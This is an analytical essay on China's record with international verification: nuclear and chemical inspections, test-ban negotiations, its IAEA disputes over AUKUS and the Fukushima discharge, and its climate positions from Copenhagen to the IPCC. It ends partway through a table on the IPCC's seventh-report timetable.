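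By 2 March 2026 China had not sent the IAEA a civilian plutonium declaration for any year from 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The other eight participating states all reported for 2024. The United States, which had skipped its 2023 report, declared 49.4 tonnes of plutonium for 2024, and Russia declared 66.1 tonnes.

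China's last declared stock of civilian plutonium was enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's measure, and tiny compared with the 379 tonnes that the other states now declare. But China has been building plants to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium makes up roughly 1 per cent of used fuel, so a plant designed to process 200 tonnes of fuel a year could yield about 2 tonnes of plutonium annually. The panel estimates China's whole military stock at 2.9 tonnes. China thus stopped reporting as its civilian stock was about to become militarily significant.

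This does not show that China has moved civilian plutonium into weapons. Its warhead numbers are growing, and a government that wants to keep rivals uncertain about its future arsenal has a reason to hide any plutonium it could use to expand it. The foreign ministry's 2026 report says that nuclear powers should disclose information voluntarily and in light of their own circumstances, which would leave China free to stop disclosing its stocks.

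### Routine inspections of the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and applies the same rules to every member. Members must declare any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) selects civilian plants to inspect and usually gives two to five days' notice. China cannot leave a qualifying plant out of its declaration without breaking the treaty, which makes this a stronger commitment than its offer to the IAEA.

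China declared former weapons production facilities but no stockpile of its own. The United States has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that could also serve as weapons.

By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). That is about 25 a year. The Chinese government says no other member has declared as many industrial facilities or received as many inspections. China has the world's largest chemical industry, so the total reflects the industry's size as well as China's cooperation. Still, China has repeatedly admitted inspectors under rules that also apply to American and European companies.

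China had its own reasons to join. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have hurt Chinese exporters. It also obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. China says Japan has missed four deadlines for this work and wants the OPCW to supervise it more closely.

### The surprise inspection nobody has requested

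The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may shield unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it cannot refuse the visit. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead.

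No government has used this right, against China or anyone else. A government that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused may have time to clean up the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed.

China did not lead the opposition to this rule during the negotiations. According to Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, unexpectedly accepted the idea in 1988. American defence and intelligence agencies then worried about foreign inspectors at their own sites, and in 1991 the United States proposed a much weaker and slower procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved of it. Australia, drawing on British ideas for protecting sensitive sites, proposed the compromise that became the treaty text.

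The American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. If other members copied these exceptions, surprise inspections would lose most of their value.

China has objected more clearly to giving the OPCW power to assign blame. In June 2018, after a Russian veto ended a joint investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible. China and Russia voted against. The OPCW later named the Syrian air force as responsible for several attacks. China's 2025 policy paper still opposes "attempts to start things anew circumventing the investigation mechanism" of the convention.

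### What could trigger a test ban inspection

China negotiated hardest over inspections in the 1994–1996 talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect explosions by picking up vibrations in the ground, sound waves and radioactive particles. Inspectors can visit a site if the data suggest a test took place there.

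China first wanted the monitoring network to include satellites and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought a dedicated satellite system far too expensive. China also opposed stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air, and it objected to sensors for the radioactive gases that leak from underground tests, arguing that these sensors were costly and would work only close to the explosion. It gave way on all these points.

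The dispute over on-site inspections was mainly about what evidence could justify a request for one. The United States wanted governments to be able to use any information, including their own intelligence. China wanted requests to rest only on data from the treaty's monitoring network. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, accused the United States of acting as a self-appointed "world police", and both China and Pakistan said false American intelligence had already harmed them. Few states had spy satellites, and those that did could use secret evidence against a rival. The United States replied that inspectors had missed Iraq's weapons programme, so no international system could be enough by itself.

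China lost most of this argument. The treaty lets a government base its request on the network's data, on its own technical means such as satellites, or both, provided it gathered the information in line with international law. Negotiators understood this condition to exclude spying. They also added a reference to respect for state sovereignty, but the United States considers that it adds no new limit, according to the official American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*.

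### Thirty votes out of 51

China did better on the number of votes needed to approve an inspection. An Executive Council of 51 states would decide on each request, and the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a simple majority. China wanted two-thirds, and Sha said that China could not sign unless the text met its concerns. He then told the United States that he could accept three-fifths, which Britain, France and Russia were already willing to agree to. The Americans did not want China to follow India in rejecting the treaty, and agreed to require 30 votes.

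| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Members whose refusal would block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, in the chair's draft | 26 | 26 |
| Agreed rule | 30 | 22 |
| Two-thirds, China's first demand | 34 | 18 |

Because the rule counts only votes in favour, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. By contrast, an inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it. Johnson notes that the change from 26 to 30 was the only substantive amendment to Ramaker's final text. This makes it an unusually clear case of one state weakening a rule by threatening to stay out of the treaty.

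Israel, India and Pakistan, like China, wanted slower inspections, with a compulsory period of consultation and a demanding vote. Israel also asked for a right to exclude facilities from the start, because it feared that hostile neighbours would demand access to its nuclear site at Dimona. Under the final rules, inspectors must arrive within about a week of a request, and once they have started, only a majority of the Council can stop them.

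### Signing without ratifying

None of these rules is in use, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, nine of which have not ratified, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). China helped set this condition by insisting that all states capable of nuclear testing join before the treaty could take effect, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Britain and Russia supported the condition, which let India, Pakistan and North Korea each block the treaty.

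China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. In 2003 its foreign minister said that the legislature was reviewing ratification, according to the CTBTO (2003), the Vienna body preparing to run the treaty. China still has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify.

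Meanwhile, China has helped to build the CTBTO's monitoring system. Its foreign ministry says it has been the second-largest contributor to the organization's budget since 2020. China gave two gas detectors of its own design to a 2014 inspection exercise, according to an earlier ministry statement, even though it had once opposed such detectors in the network. It also agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, but progress has been slow. The CTBTO certified four of the stations in 2017, according to its *Remarkable progress*, two decades after China signed the treaty, and China has yet to choose a site for one in Beijing.

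In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, as Hansler and Atwood (2026) report in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. He said China had used "decoupling", which means exploding a device inside a large cavern to muffle the shock. The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, replied that the network had detected nothing resembling a test that day. The network reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, however, so a smaller test could have gone undetected. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the claims "entirely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing, according to TAG24's *China responds to nuclear test allegations from the US* (2026).

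An on-site inspection could have tested the American claim and perhaps cleared China. The United States fought for the inspection procedure, but no government can request an inspection until the treaty takes effect.

### Where China's consent stops

The table compares China's record with those of the United States and Russia.

| Commitment | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | In force since 2002, limited | In force since 2009, with a security exemption | In force since 2007, limited |
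| Civilian plutonium reports | None for any year after 2016 | Skipped 2023, then resumed | Still reports |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | Declared none | Finished destroying it in 2023, 11 years late | Said in 2017 that it had destroyed everything; Western governments blame it for later nerve agent attacks |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
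| Foreign inspection of nuclear forces | Never | Mutual inspections with Russia until 2020 | Mutual inspections with the United States until 2020 |

China's conduct differs most from that of the United States and Russia in the last row. For three decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile and bomber bases under bilateral treaties. China says that its arsenal is far smaller and that it would not be "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask it to join arms control talks with them yet. It also argues that states should design verification for a specific treaty rather than develop a general model in advance.

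Other major powers also accepted the inspections that China has accepted, often before China did. The rules limit what inspectors can see, and China knows beforehand which places they may visit. China chose the nuclear facilities itself. For chemical facilities, the convention sets the criteria, but inspectors still go only to sites that China has declared. Under these treaties, no international inspector has visited a Chinese site in response to another government's suspicion of a violation there.

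China resisted arrangements that would have given its rivals more control. It opposed the use of foreign intelligence, a low threshold for approving inspections, and a stronger role for inspectors in assigning blame. In 1996 it also objected to extra monitoring near its test site at Lop Nor, saying the area was already monitored more closely than most. The United States settled the dispute by having a station in Kazakhstan moved closer to the Chinese border, a step that did not need China's explicit agreement. China was also wary of outside checks on its climate reporting, but it has demanded closer IAEA scrutiny of Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines and Japan's release of water from Fukushima.

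## Disputes brought to the IAEA over AUKUS and Fukushima

A member of the IAEA can ask its governing bodies to put a subject on their agenda, which obliges other governments to answer in front of the membership. China has used this right against Australia, Britain and the United States over AUKUS. In its dispute with Japan over Fukushima, China contested the findings of an IAEA safety review and banned Japanese seafood. Both disputes involved a real technical question as well as a political one.

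### The gap in the rules on submarine fuel

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that would supply Australia with eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Australia from acquiring nuclear weapons, but Australia's safeguards agreement with the IAEA provides for other military uses of nuclear material.

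Article 14 of that agreement lets Australia take material out of normal safeguards for a military purpose the treaty does not ban. Australia must first make a separate arrangement with the agency on when the checks stop and resume. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) adds that Australia must tell the agency the fuel's expected quantity and composition before it arrives.

Inspectors can account for the fuel before it enters a submarine and after it comes out, but they cannot routinely check it in between, because the submarine is at sea and its reactor design is secret. Australia's reactors would arrive sealed, with enough fuel for about 33 years, according to InDepthNews.

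The fuel would also be weapon-grade. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (Rauf, 2026) gives its enrichment as 93 per cent or more. Russia has estimated the total at about two tonnes. The IAEA counts 25 kg of such uranium as enough for one bomb, so two tonnes would be enough for 80.

Australia would find it hard to divert the submarine fuel, since it has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or open the reactors. Rauf, a former IAEA official, asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. The wider concern is the precedent, because a state that enriches its own uranium could also use Article 14 to withdraw material from inspection. No country has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, though Brazil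 and South Korea are also negotiating one.

### China's campaign against AUKUS

China first raised AUKUS at the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors in November 2021 and has raised it repeatedly since. In June 2022 China's ambassador, Wang Qun, said the Board had set up a formal agenda item on the subject by consensus, according to People's Daily's *China reiterates concern over AUKUS-related nuclear material transfer* (2022). The AUKUS governments say the item has never had consensus support. Both accounts could be partly right if the Board adopted the agenda without a vote despite the three governments' objections.

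By September 2022, governments were competing over the agenda itself. AUKUS came up under three separate items at that month's Board meetings, and China complained that the AUKUS governments had forced in an item that duplicated China's. China also submitted a draft resolution on AUKUS to the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the agency's members.

The draft resolution in the IAEA's *Communication dated 23 September 2022 received from the Permanent Mission of China* (2022) would have opened a consultation among all members to agree on safeguards for every stage of the submarine project. Their recommendations would then have gone to the Board or the General Conference for endorsement. Under the existing procedure, the agency's permanent staff negotiate with Australia in confidence, and the director general, Rafael Grossi, sends the result to the Board. China has a seat on the Board,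 and the resolution would also have given it a part in the negotiation.

China revised the draft three times but withdrew it on 30 September. Wang told the conference that some countries still had differing views and that China would "stop promoting" the text, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2022). Indian officials said China withdrew because it could not win a majority, The Wire's *At IAEA India Helps to Stop Chinese Roadblock to AUKUS* reported. The officials also claimed some of the credit for India, so they were not neutral, but a government confident of winning would have had little reason to withdraw.

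China's mission said it had thwarted an amendment that the AUKUS governments hoped would legitimise their project, according to China Daily's *China thwarts proposal on legitimizing AUKUS's nuclear submarine deal at IAEA meeting* (2022). The Dutch delegate welcomed that the governments concerned had avoided proposing more texts, which suggests that both sides gave something up. Earlier in the same meeting, China had withdrawn its amendments to a resolution on North Korea, which then passed by consensus.

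### Which of China's arguments others accept

In the debate after the withdrawal, few members disputed China's point that naval reactors pose a problem for safeguards. Malaysia objected that weapon-grade fuel would undermine the agency's efforts to move civilian users to less dangerous uranium. Egypt, Pakistan and Indonesia wanted member states to keep discussing the subject because Australia's arrangement would set a precedent. Rauf makes similar criticisms and says that, more than four years after the announcement, there is little sign that the Board has a clear picture of the reactors or their fuel.

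China's legal argument had much less support. Wang said that the transfer of the fuel would itself violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that Australia could not rely on the exemption, and that Grossi had no authority to decide the question alone. Brazil and Argentina replied that the treaty does not prohibit naval propulsion. Brazil had an interest in that answer because it is developing its own nuclear-powered submarine. But even Rauf, who opposes the exemption, calls it a "loophole" in the safeguards system, which implies that the rules allow it.

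South Africa took a narrower position that is harder to dismiss. It distinguished submarines that a country develops itself from those that rely on a nuclear power's material, and called the AUKUS transfer a "potential breach" of the treaty. The committee that wrote the model agreement in the early 1970s kept records that might show whether it had such transfers in mind. The agency has quoted from these records in a report but has not released them, according to InDepthNews' *IAEA safeguards the continuing challenge of nuclear submarines*.

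Brazil and India said the director general was within his mandate in dealing directly with the governments concerned. The Board will still receive the finished arrangement "for appropriate action", although members disagree about how much control that gives them.

China's call for openness would be more credible if China applied the same standard to itself. It wants the AUKUS governments to report on every stage of their project, but it has not published figures on its own civilian plutonium for any year after 2016. Stricter rules on Article 14 would also not restrict China's submarines, because the article applies only to states without nuclear weapons.

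### Effects on the agency's work

The campaign did not stop the IAEA's work on AUKUS. Agency officials held eleven technical meetings with the three governments between September 2021 and March 2023, according to IAEA (2023). In May 2023 inspectors visited an Australian naval base and checked the planned construction site, and they have since taken environmental samples. Talks on the arrangement were continuing in 2026.

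There is little evidence that China delayed Australia's safeguards arrangement with the IAEA either. Australia does not expect its first submarine until the early 2030s, and its agreement with Britain and the United States bars the transfer of any nuclear material until the arrangement is in place, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. Brazil, which China's agenda item does not cover, has no arrangement yet either, although Rauf says its talks have reportedly made more progress.

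China may have changed how AUKUS is discussed at the IAEA. The AUKUS governments at first claimed that they would set the non-proliferation standard for all other states. Rauf reports that after objections, notably from China, they said they would define procedures only for their own programme. In March 2023, however, they still promised an approach that "sets the strongest precedent". Grossi now reports to the Board regularly on naval propulsion, which is useful to every member, but he had promised from the start to keep it informed.

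The downside is that the dispute returns at every regular Board meeting. FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) records that on 10 September 2026 Britain, speaking for the three AUKUS governments, again rejected China's claims and complained that the item wasted time and money. Later that month the General Conference discussed AUKUS for the fifth session running, a Russian envoy said, according to the Russian news site 72news, citing the state news agency TASS.

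The damage to the agency's standing is harder to measure. In 2022 China accused the AUKUS governments of coercing Grossi into publishing misleading reports, while Russia said it had full confidence in him. In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the agency's leaders were acting "clearly under the most severe pressure from the United States and Britain", according to *AUKUS Poses Nuclear Proliferation Threat* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

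AUKUS is unlikely to be the only reason for the change, because the Board is also divided over Iran, North Korea and attacks on nuclear facilities, as InDepthNews notes. In the 2022 debate, many other governments, including Germany, France, Japan and Canada, expressed confidence in the agency.

### From Australia to South Korea

In November 2026 China extended its argument to South Korea's planned submarines. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, China's ambassador, Li Song, told the Board that it and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel, instead of leaving this to technical talks between the agency and Seoul. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate.

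South Korea plans to fuel its submarines with uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, which is far less suitable for weapons than Australia's fuel. China's objection therefore does not depend on the fuel being weapon-grade. It could reflect a consistent view that states should not transfer nuclear material to each other for military use, or opposition to American allies having new submarines near its coast.

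Whichever motive is stronger, the procedure China proposes would let it or any other IAEA member block an arrangement that the Board can approve by majority. All of the agency's members, of which there were 178 in 2024, would have to agree first.

### The water at Fukushima

Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant suffered meltdowns after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Water used to cool the melted fuel becomes radioactive. A treatment system removes most of the contamination, but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself. By 2021 the plant's operator, TEPCO, was storing more than a million tonnes of treated water in tanks. That April, Japan announced that it would release the water into the sea.

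TEPCO, the plant's operator, dilutes the water until it contains no more than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, one-fortieth of Japan's regulatory limit of 60,000, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The batch that TEPCO began releasing on 26 October 2026 held about 7,800 tonnes of water and 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, according to People's Daily's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is about 180,000 becquerels per litre before dilution, or three times the limit, so TEPCO has to dilute the water about 120-fold to reach 1,500.

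Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan, and the two signed terms in July 2021. The agency's task force included experts from China, South Korea and Russia, according to TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". It also said it would have to re-examine many of the technical questions once the releases began.

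The IAEA assessed a plan Japan had already chosen, so its finding that the discharge was safe did not settle whether Japan should have consulted its neighbours or kept the water in tanks. China objected on those grounds, calling the discharge unilateral and the water "nuclear-contaminated". It also argued that water exposed to melted fuel differs from the tritium-containing water that working reactors, including China's, routinely release. That difference is a fair reason to check carefully for other radioactive substances, but it is not evidence that the treatment failed to remove them.

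### A ban that followed the politics

The table sets China's trade measures beside events at the plant.

| Date | The water and the IAEA | China's rules on Japanese seafood |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Meltdowns release radiation | Substantial restrictions, which China later eases in part |
| August 2023 | Discharge begins, seven weeks after the IAEA's report | Ban on all Japanese seafood |
| September 2024 | Japan agrees to extra sampling under the IAEA, with Chinese participation | China promises to resume imports gradually |
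| June 2025 | Sampling finds nothing abnormal | Ban lifted, except for ten prefectures |
| November 2025 | Discharge continues | Imports halted again after the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan |
| February 2026 | Chinese representatives help choose fish for IAEA tests | Halt still in place |

In 2022 China bought ¥87.1 billion of Japanese marine products, more than any other country, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*. In 2024 it bought ¥6.1 billion, all of it non-food products such as pearls and koi carp. Japan's total marine exports fell by only ¥26.4 billion over the same period, so increased sales to other markets offset about two-thirds of the lost sales to China.

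When China reopened its market to Japanese seafood in 2025, its customs authority cited international monitoring and China's own sampling, and required a Japanese radiation certificate for each export, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. The renewed halt is difficult to explain on scientific grounds. Only months earlier, China had said that its own sampling of the discharged water showed nothing abnormal. The halt followed comments by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about a possible conflict over Taiwan, and China's foreign ministry said that the Chinese people were very unhappy with Japan, according to Jiji Press' *15 years on*.

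China's objections probably improved the monitoring of the discharge, though they did not delay it. The IAEA already kept staff at the plant and published live data from TEPCO. The 2024 arrangement added samples that a hostile government had helped take, which makes the results harder to dismiss. AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), a summary of the agency's latest report, says that Chinese and Russian representatives helped select the seafood and that the participating laboratories' results were consistent with the 2023 conclusions.

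China's continued participation suggests that it still accepts the IAEA as a competent judge of the measurements, but those measurements have not kept the seafood trade open or persuaded everyone in Japan. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) reported that the national federation of fishing cooperatives repeated its opposition to the discharge in August 2026, partly because its members have not recovered their lost markets.

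TEPCO released 172,700 tonnes of water in the first three years and still had about 1.24 million tonnes in its tanks, according to Japan Today's *170,000 tons of Fukushima plant treated water released in 3 years*. At that pace the discharge would take more than 20 years even if no new water accumulated, so China could cite it for a long time as grounds for new restrictions.

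## China's climate position from Copenhagen to Paris

People who think China can move from obstruction to agreement usually cite the climate talks. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, China resisted outside checks on its emissions and helped remove numerical emissions targets from the deal. Six years later it accepted the Paris Agreement, which has one set of reporting rules for rich and developing countries. Both conferences made decisions by consensus, so the decision rule does not explain the change.

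### What China refused at Copenhagen

Governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits, which bound only industrialised countries. The United States had little to offer, because the Obama administration had conceded a month earlier that Congress would not pass a climate law in time.

China came to Copenhagen with a pledge to cut the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. Such a target lets emissions grow if the economy grows fast enough. If output rose by 8 per cent a year, it would more than triple over the 15 years, and China could meet its pledge even if emissions rose by 74 to 90 per cent.

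According to Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities*, China rejected any specific target for 2050, for rich or developing countries, would not support a call for a binding treaty within the next year, and until the last minute opposed any wording that might lead to international verification. Lee, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, writes in the commentary *China Fears Climate Change Openness* that the United States had made its support for a $100 billion fund for poor countries conditional on "transparent verification" by all major nations.

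China argued that the countries that had caused climate change should act first. According to a Hoover Institution essay, Premier Wen Jiabao said in Copenhagen that developed countries had produced 80 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions since the Industrial Revolution.

This argument does not explain why China objected when rich countries tried to state their own target, an 80 per cent cut by 2050. China objected because that target, combined with a goal of halving global emissions, would have capped China's emissions without mentioning China. Suppose rich and developing countries each emit 50 of the world's 100 units. If the total is halved and rich countries cut their emissions by 80 per cent, to 10 units, developing countries are left with 40, a fifth less than before, although they have most of the world's people and economic growth.

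### Conflicting accounts of the failure

The best-known account of the Copenhagen talks is *Copenhague* (Lynas, 2009). Lynas, a British writer who advised the Maldives and sat in on the leaders' final talks, said that China "wrecked the talks" on purpose so that Western leaders would take the blame. According to him, Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, asked why rich countries could not even mention their own targets, and gave up when the Chinese delegate still refused. He said that China, with some Indian support, then replaced a commitment that global emissions would peak by 2020 with "as soon as possible".

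Others thought it one-sided to blame China for the outcome at Copenhagen. Dialogue Earth's *When China said no* argued that the United States was happy with a weak accord, since Congress was not ready for a binding one, and that India also refused caps. ALAI's *Echoes from Copenhagen* accepted that China had made mistakes but called the portrayal of China as the spoiler inaccurate and unfair.

These accounts differ more on China's motives than on events. Brookings, like Lynas, reports that China rejected the 2050 figures. But Lynas inferred that China planned to shift the blame, and he was working for a low-lying island state with a strong interest in strict targets.

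The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms of the Copenhagen Accord. China agreed to report on its climate measures every two years and to accept international "consultations and analysis", provided that these respected its sovereignty. China had weakened the text, but it was other governments, including Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan, that prevented its adoption. Because of their opposition, the conference only resolved to "take note" of the accord, as The New York Review of Books described.

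### How the Paris Agreement works

Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new target every five years, and each should go further than the last. It must also take domestic measures aimed at meeting its target, but it does not break the treaty if it falls short.

The stricter obligations concern reporting. Every two years a government must publish an inventory of its emissions and describe its progress. Outside experts review the report, and other governments can ask questions about it. The agreement requires this process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and to respect sovereignty.

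Developing countries can claim flexibility if they lack the capacity to meet the full rules. They may report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven, use inventory data that are a year older, or decline a visit by reviewers. Each country decides whether it needs flexibility. It must say which rule it cannot meet and when it expects to improve, but the reviewers may not question its decision. China counts as a developing country under this system.

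The United States and China settled much of this before the Paris conference. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. In September 2015 they jointly endorsed a common reporting system with flexibility for developing countries that needed it.

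### What changed between 2009 and 2015

China's interests had begun to shift before Copenhagen. In *China in Copenhagen*, Conrad (2012) described a contradiction between China's energetic climate policy at home and its rigid position abroad. He argued that the leadership was undecided and had not yet brought its new interests into the negotiations.

Air pollution made coal a political problem. In January 2013 fine-particle levels in Beijing rose to more than 20 times the WHO's daily guideline, and that September the government ordered limits on coal use around the largest cities. Pollution cannot fully explain China's shift on climate, because power stations can filter out soot and sulphur without cutting carbon dioxide. China was also becoming the dominant maker of solar panels and the largest market for wind turbines, so other countries' climate policies created customers for its companies.

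Slower growth probably mattered more. In 2015 China promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 60 to 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030, which works out at about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, emissions rise by nearly 6 per cent a year if the economy grows by 10 per cent, as it did around 2010. They rise by under 3 per cent if growth is 7 per cent, as in 2015, and stop rising once growth falls to about 4 per cent. ECFR's *A danger or an opportunity?*, a review of the Chinese debate after Copenhagen, found that China would not sacrifice growth for international commitments but did want to restructure its economy. By 2015 China could promise to peak its emissions without making that sacrifice.

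American diplomacy helped with the timing. The US Senate had resolved unanimously in 1997 not to accept a climate treaty that bound only rich countries, so Obama needed a visible Chinese commitment. China got a treaty without imposed limits. But American pressure does not explain why China stayed. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2020 and again in 2026, and China remained a party both times.

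### How far China moved and how far the treaty did

| Subject | China's position in 2009 | Paris Agreement or China's 2015 pledge | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| National targets | No internationally negotiated limit on China | Each government sets its own | The treaty |
| Global numbers | No 2050 emissions target and no peak year | No emissions figure for 2050; a peak "as soon as possible" | The treaty |
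| China's own pledge | Lower emissions per unit of output | Also a peak in carbon dioxide around 2030 | China |
| Outside checks | None, until the final hours | Regular reports and expert review, with flexibility | Both |
| Rich and developing countries | Separate obligations, as under Kyoto | One system, though only rich countries must provide finance | Mostly China |

The table suggests that the two sides moved about equally, but some concessions were harder to make than others. The treaty became weaker on binding limits and global figures, which could have forced China to cut emissions faster than it wanted. China gave way on reporting and on a peak date that it chose itself. Changes in the treaty probably closed somewhat more than half of the gap. Even the "as soon as possible" wording that angered Lynas in 2009 is in the Paris Agreement.

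The treaty moved toward national pledges to suit the United States as well as China. The United States wanted pledges because a treaty with binding emission limits would have needed the Senate's approval. China's position also changed in meaningful ways. In 2009 it had offered no date after which its emissions would stop growing, and it had treated regular international review as a threat to its sovereignty.

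### The 2035 target and the conference in Antalya

In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This was China's first target for an absolute reduction, and its first to cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. He did not say when the peak would come or how high it would be. If emissions rose 5 per cent from their 2025 level before peaking, a 7 per cent cut would leave them only about 2 per cent below that level. Some analysts had called for a cut of about 30 per cent.

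The 2026 climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November without an overall agreement. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the final text, which did not mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Britain also rejected it (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). These governments withheld consent because they wanted a stronger text.

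The Turkish presidency described the deadlock as one between the EU and the Arab group. Its sources said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels but the EU then objected to provisions on trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The conference also failed to adopt a decision on cutting emissions, which Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed, according to an Indian think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

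None of these accounts names China as an objector. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026) reported that Li Gao, the head of China's delegation, said China was deeply disappointed and warned against "mutual recriminations". China burns more than half of the world's coal, so it would have lost little from a text that left out fossil fuels, and it did not have to argue publicly for the omission.

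### Line-by-line approval of climate science

Governments also negotiate over the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member states, assesses published climate research. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write each report. Experts review it first, then experts and governments, then governments alone.

Government delegates then approve the short "summary for policymakers" line by line, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Any state can hold up a sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments can more easily delete or blur a finding than reverse it. Governments do not rewrite the chapters, where a finding deleted from the summary usually survives.

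Press reports have linked China to two well-known changes. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia reportedly objected to a statement of "very high confidence" that warming was affecting many natural systems, and the published sentence gives no confidence level. In 2014 governments cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. China, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia were reportedly among the objectors. The charts would have highlighted how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries, and the objectors feared the income groups could become a basis for new obligations.

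Other states have done the same. In 2007 the United States reportedly secured the removal of a passage about severe economic damage in North America. Comments leaked in 2021 showed Saudi Arabia, Australia and Japan resisting findings on fossil fuels, and Brazil and Argentina resisting findings on meat.

China's share of these edits is hard to measure because the IPCC's session reports do not name speakers. In March 2026 Germany and France asked for more transparency. Saudi Arabia rejected a full record and suggested identifying speakers only as coming from a "developed or developing country". Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that an IPCC vice-chair, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, complained in 2025 that some delegates, whom she did not identify, had tried to remove terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" from the outlines of the next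 reports.

### The dispute over the seventh report

China's position on the timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment is better documented. The assessment's three main reports cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Many governments want all three in time for the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress that ends at the climate conference of November 2028. By October 2026 delegates had narrowed the timetable to four options, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

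| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Reports ready before the conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
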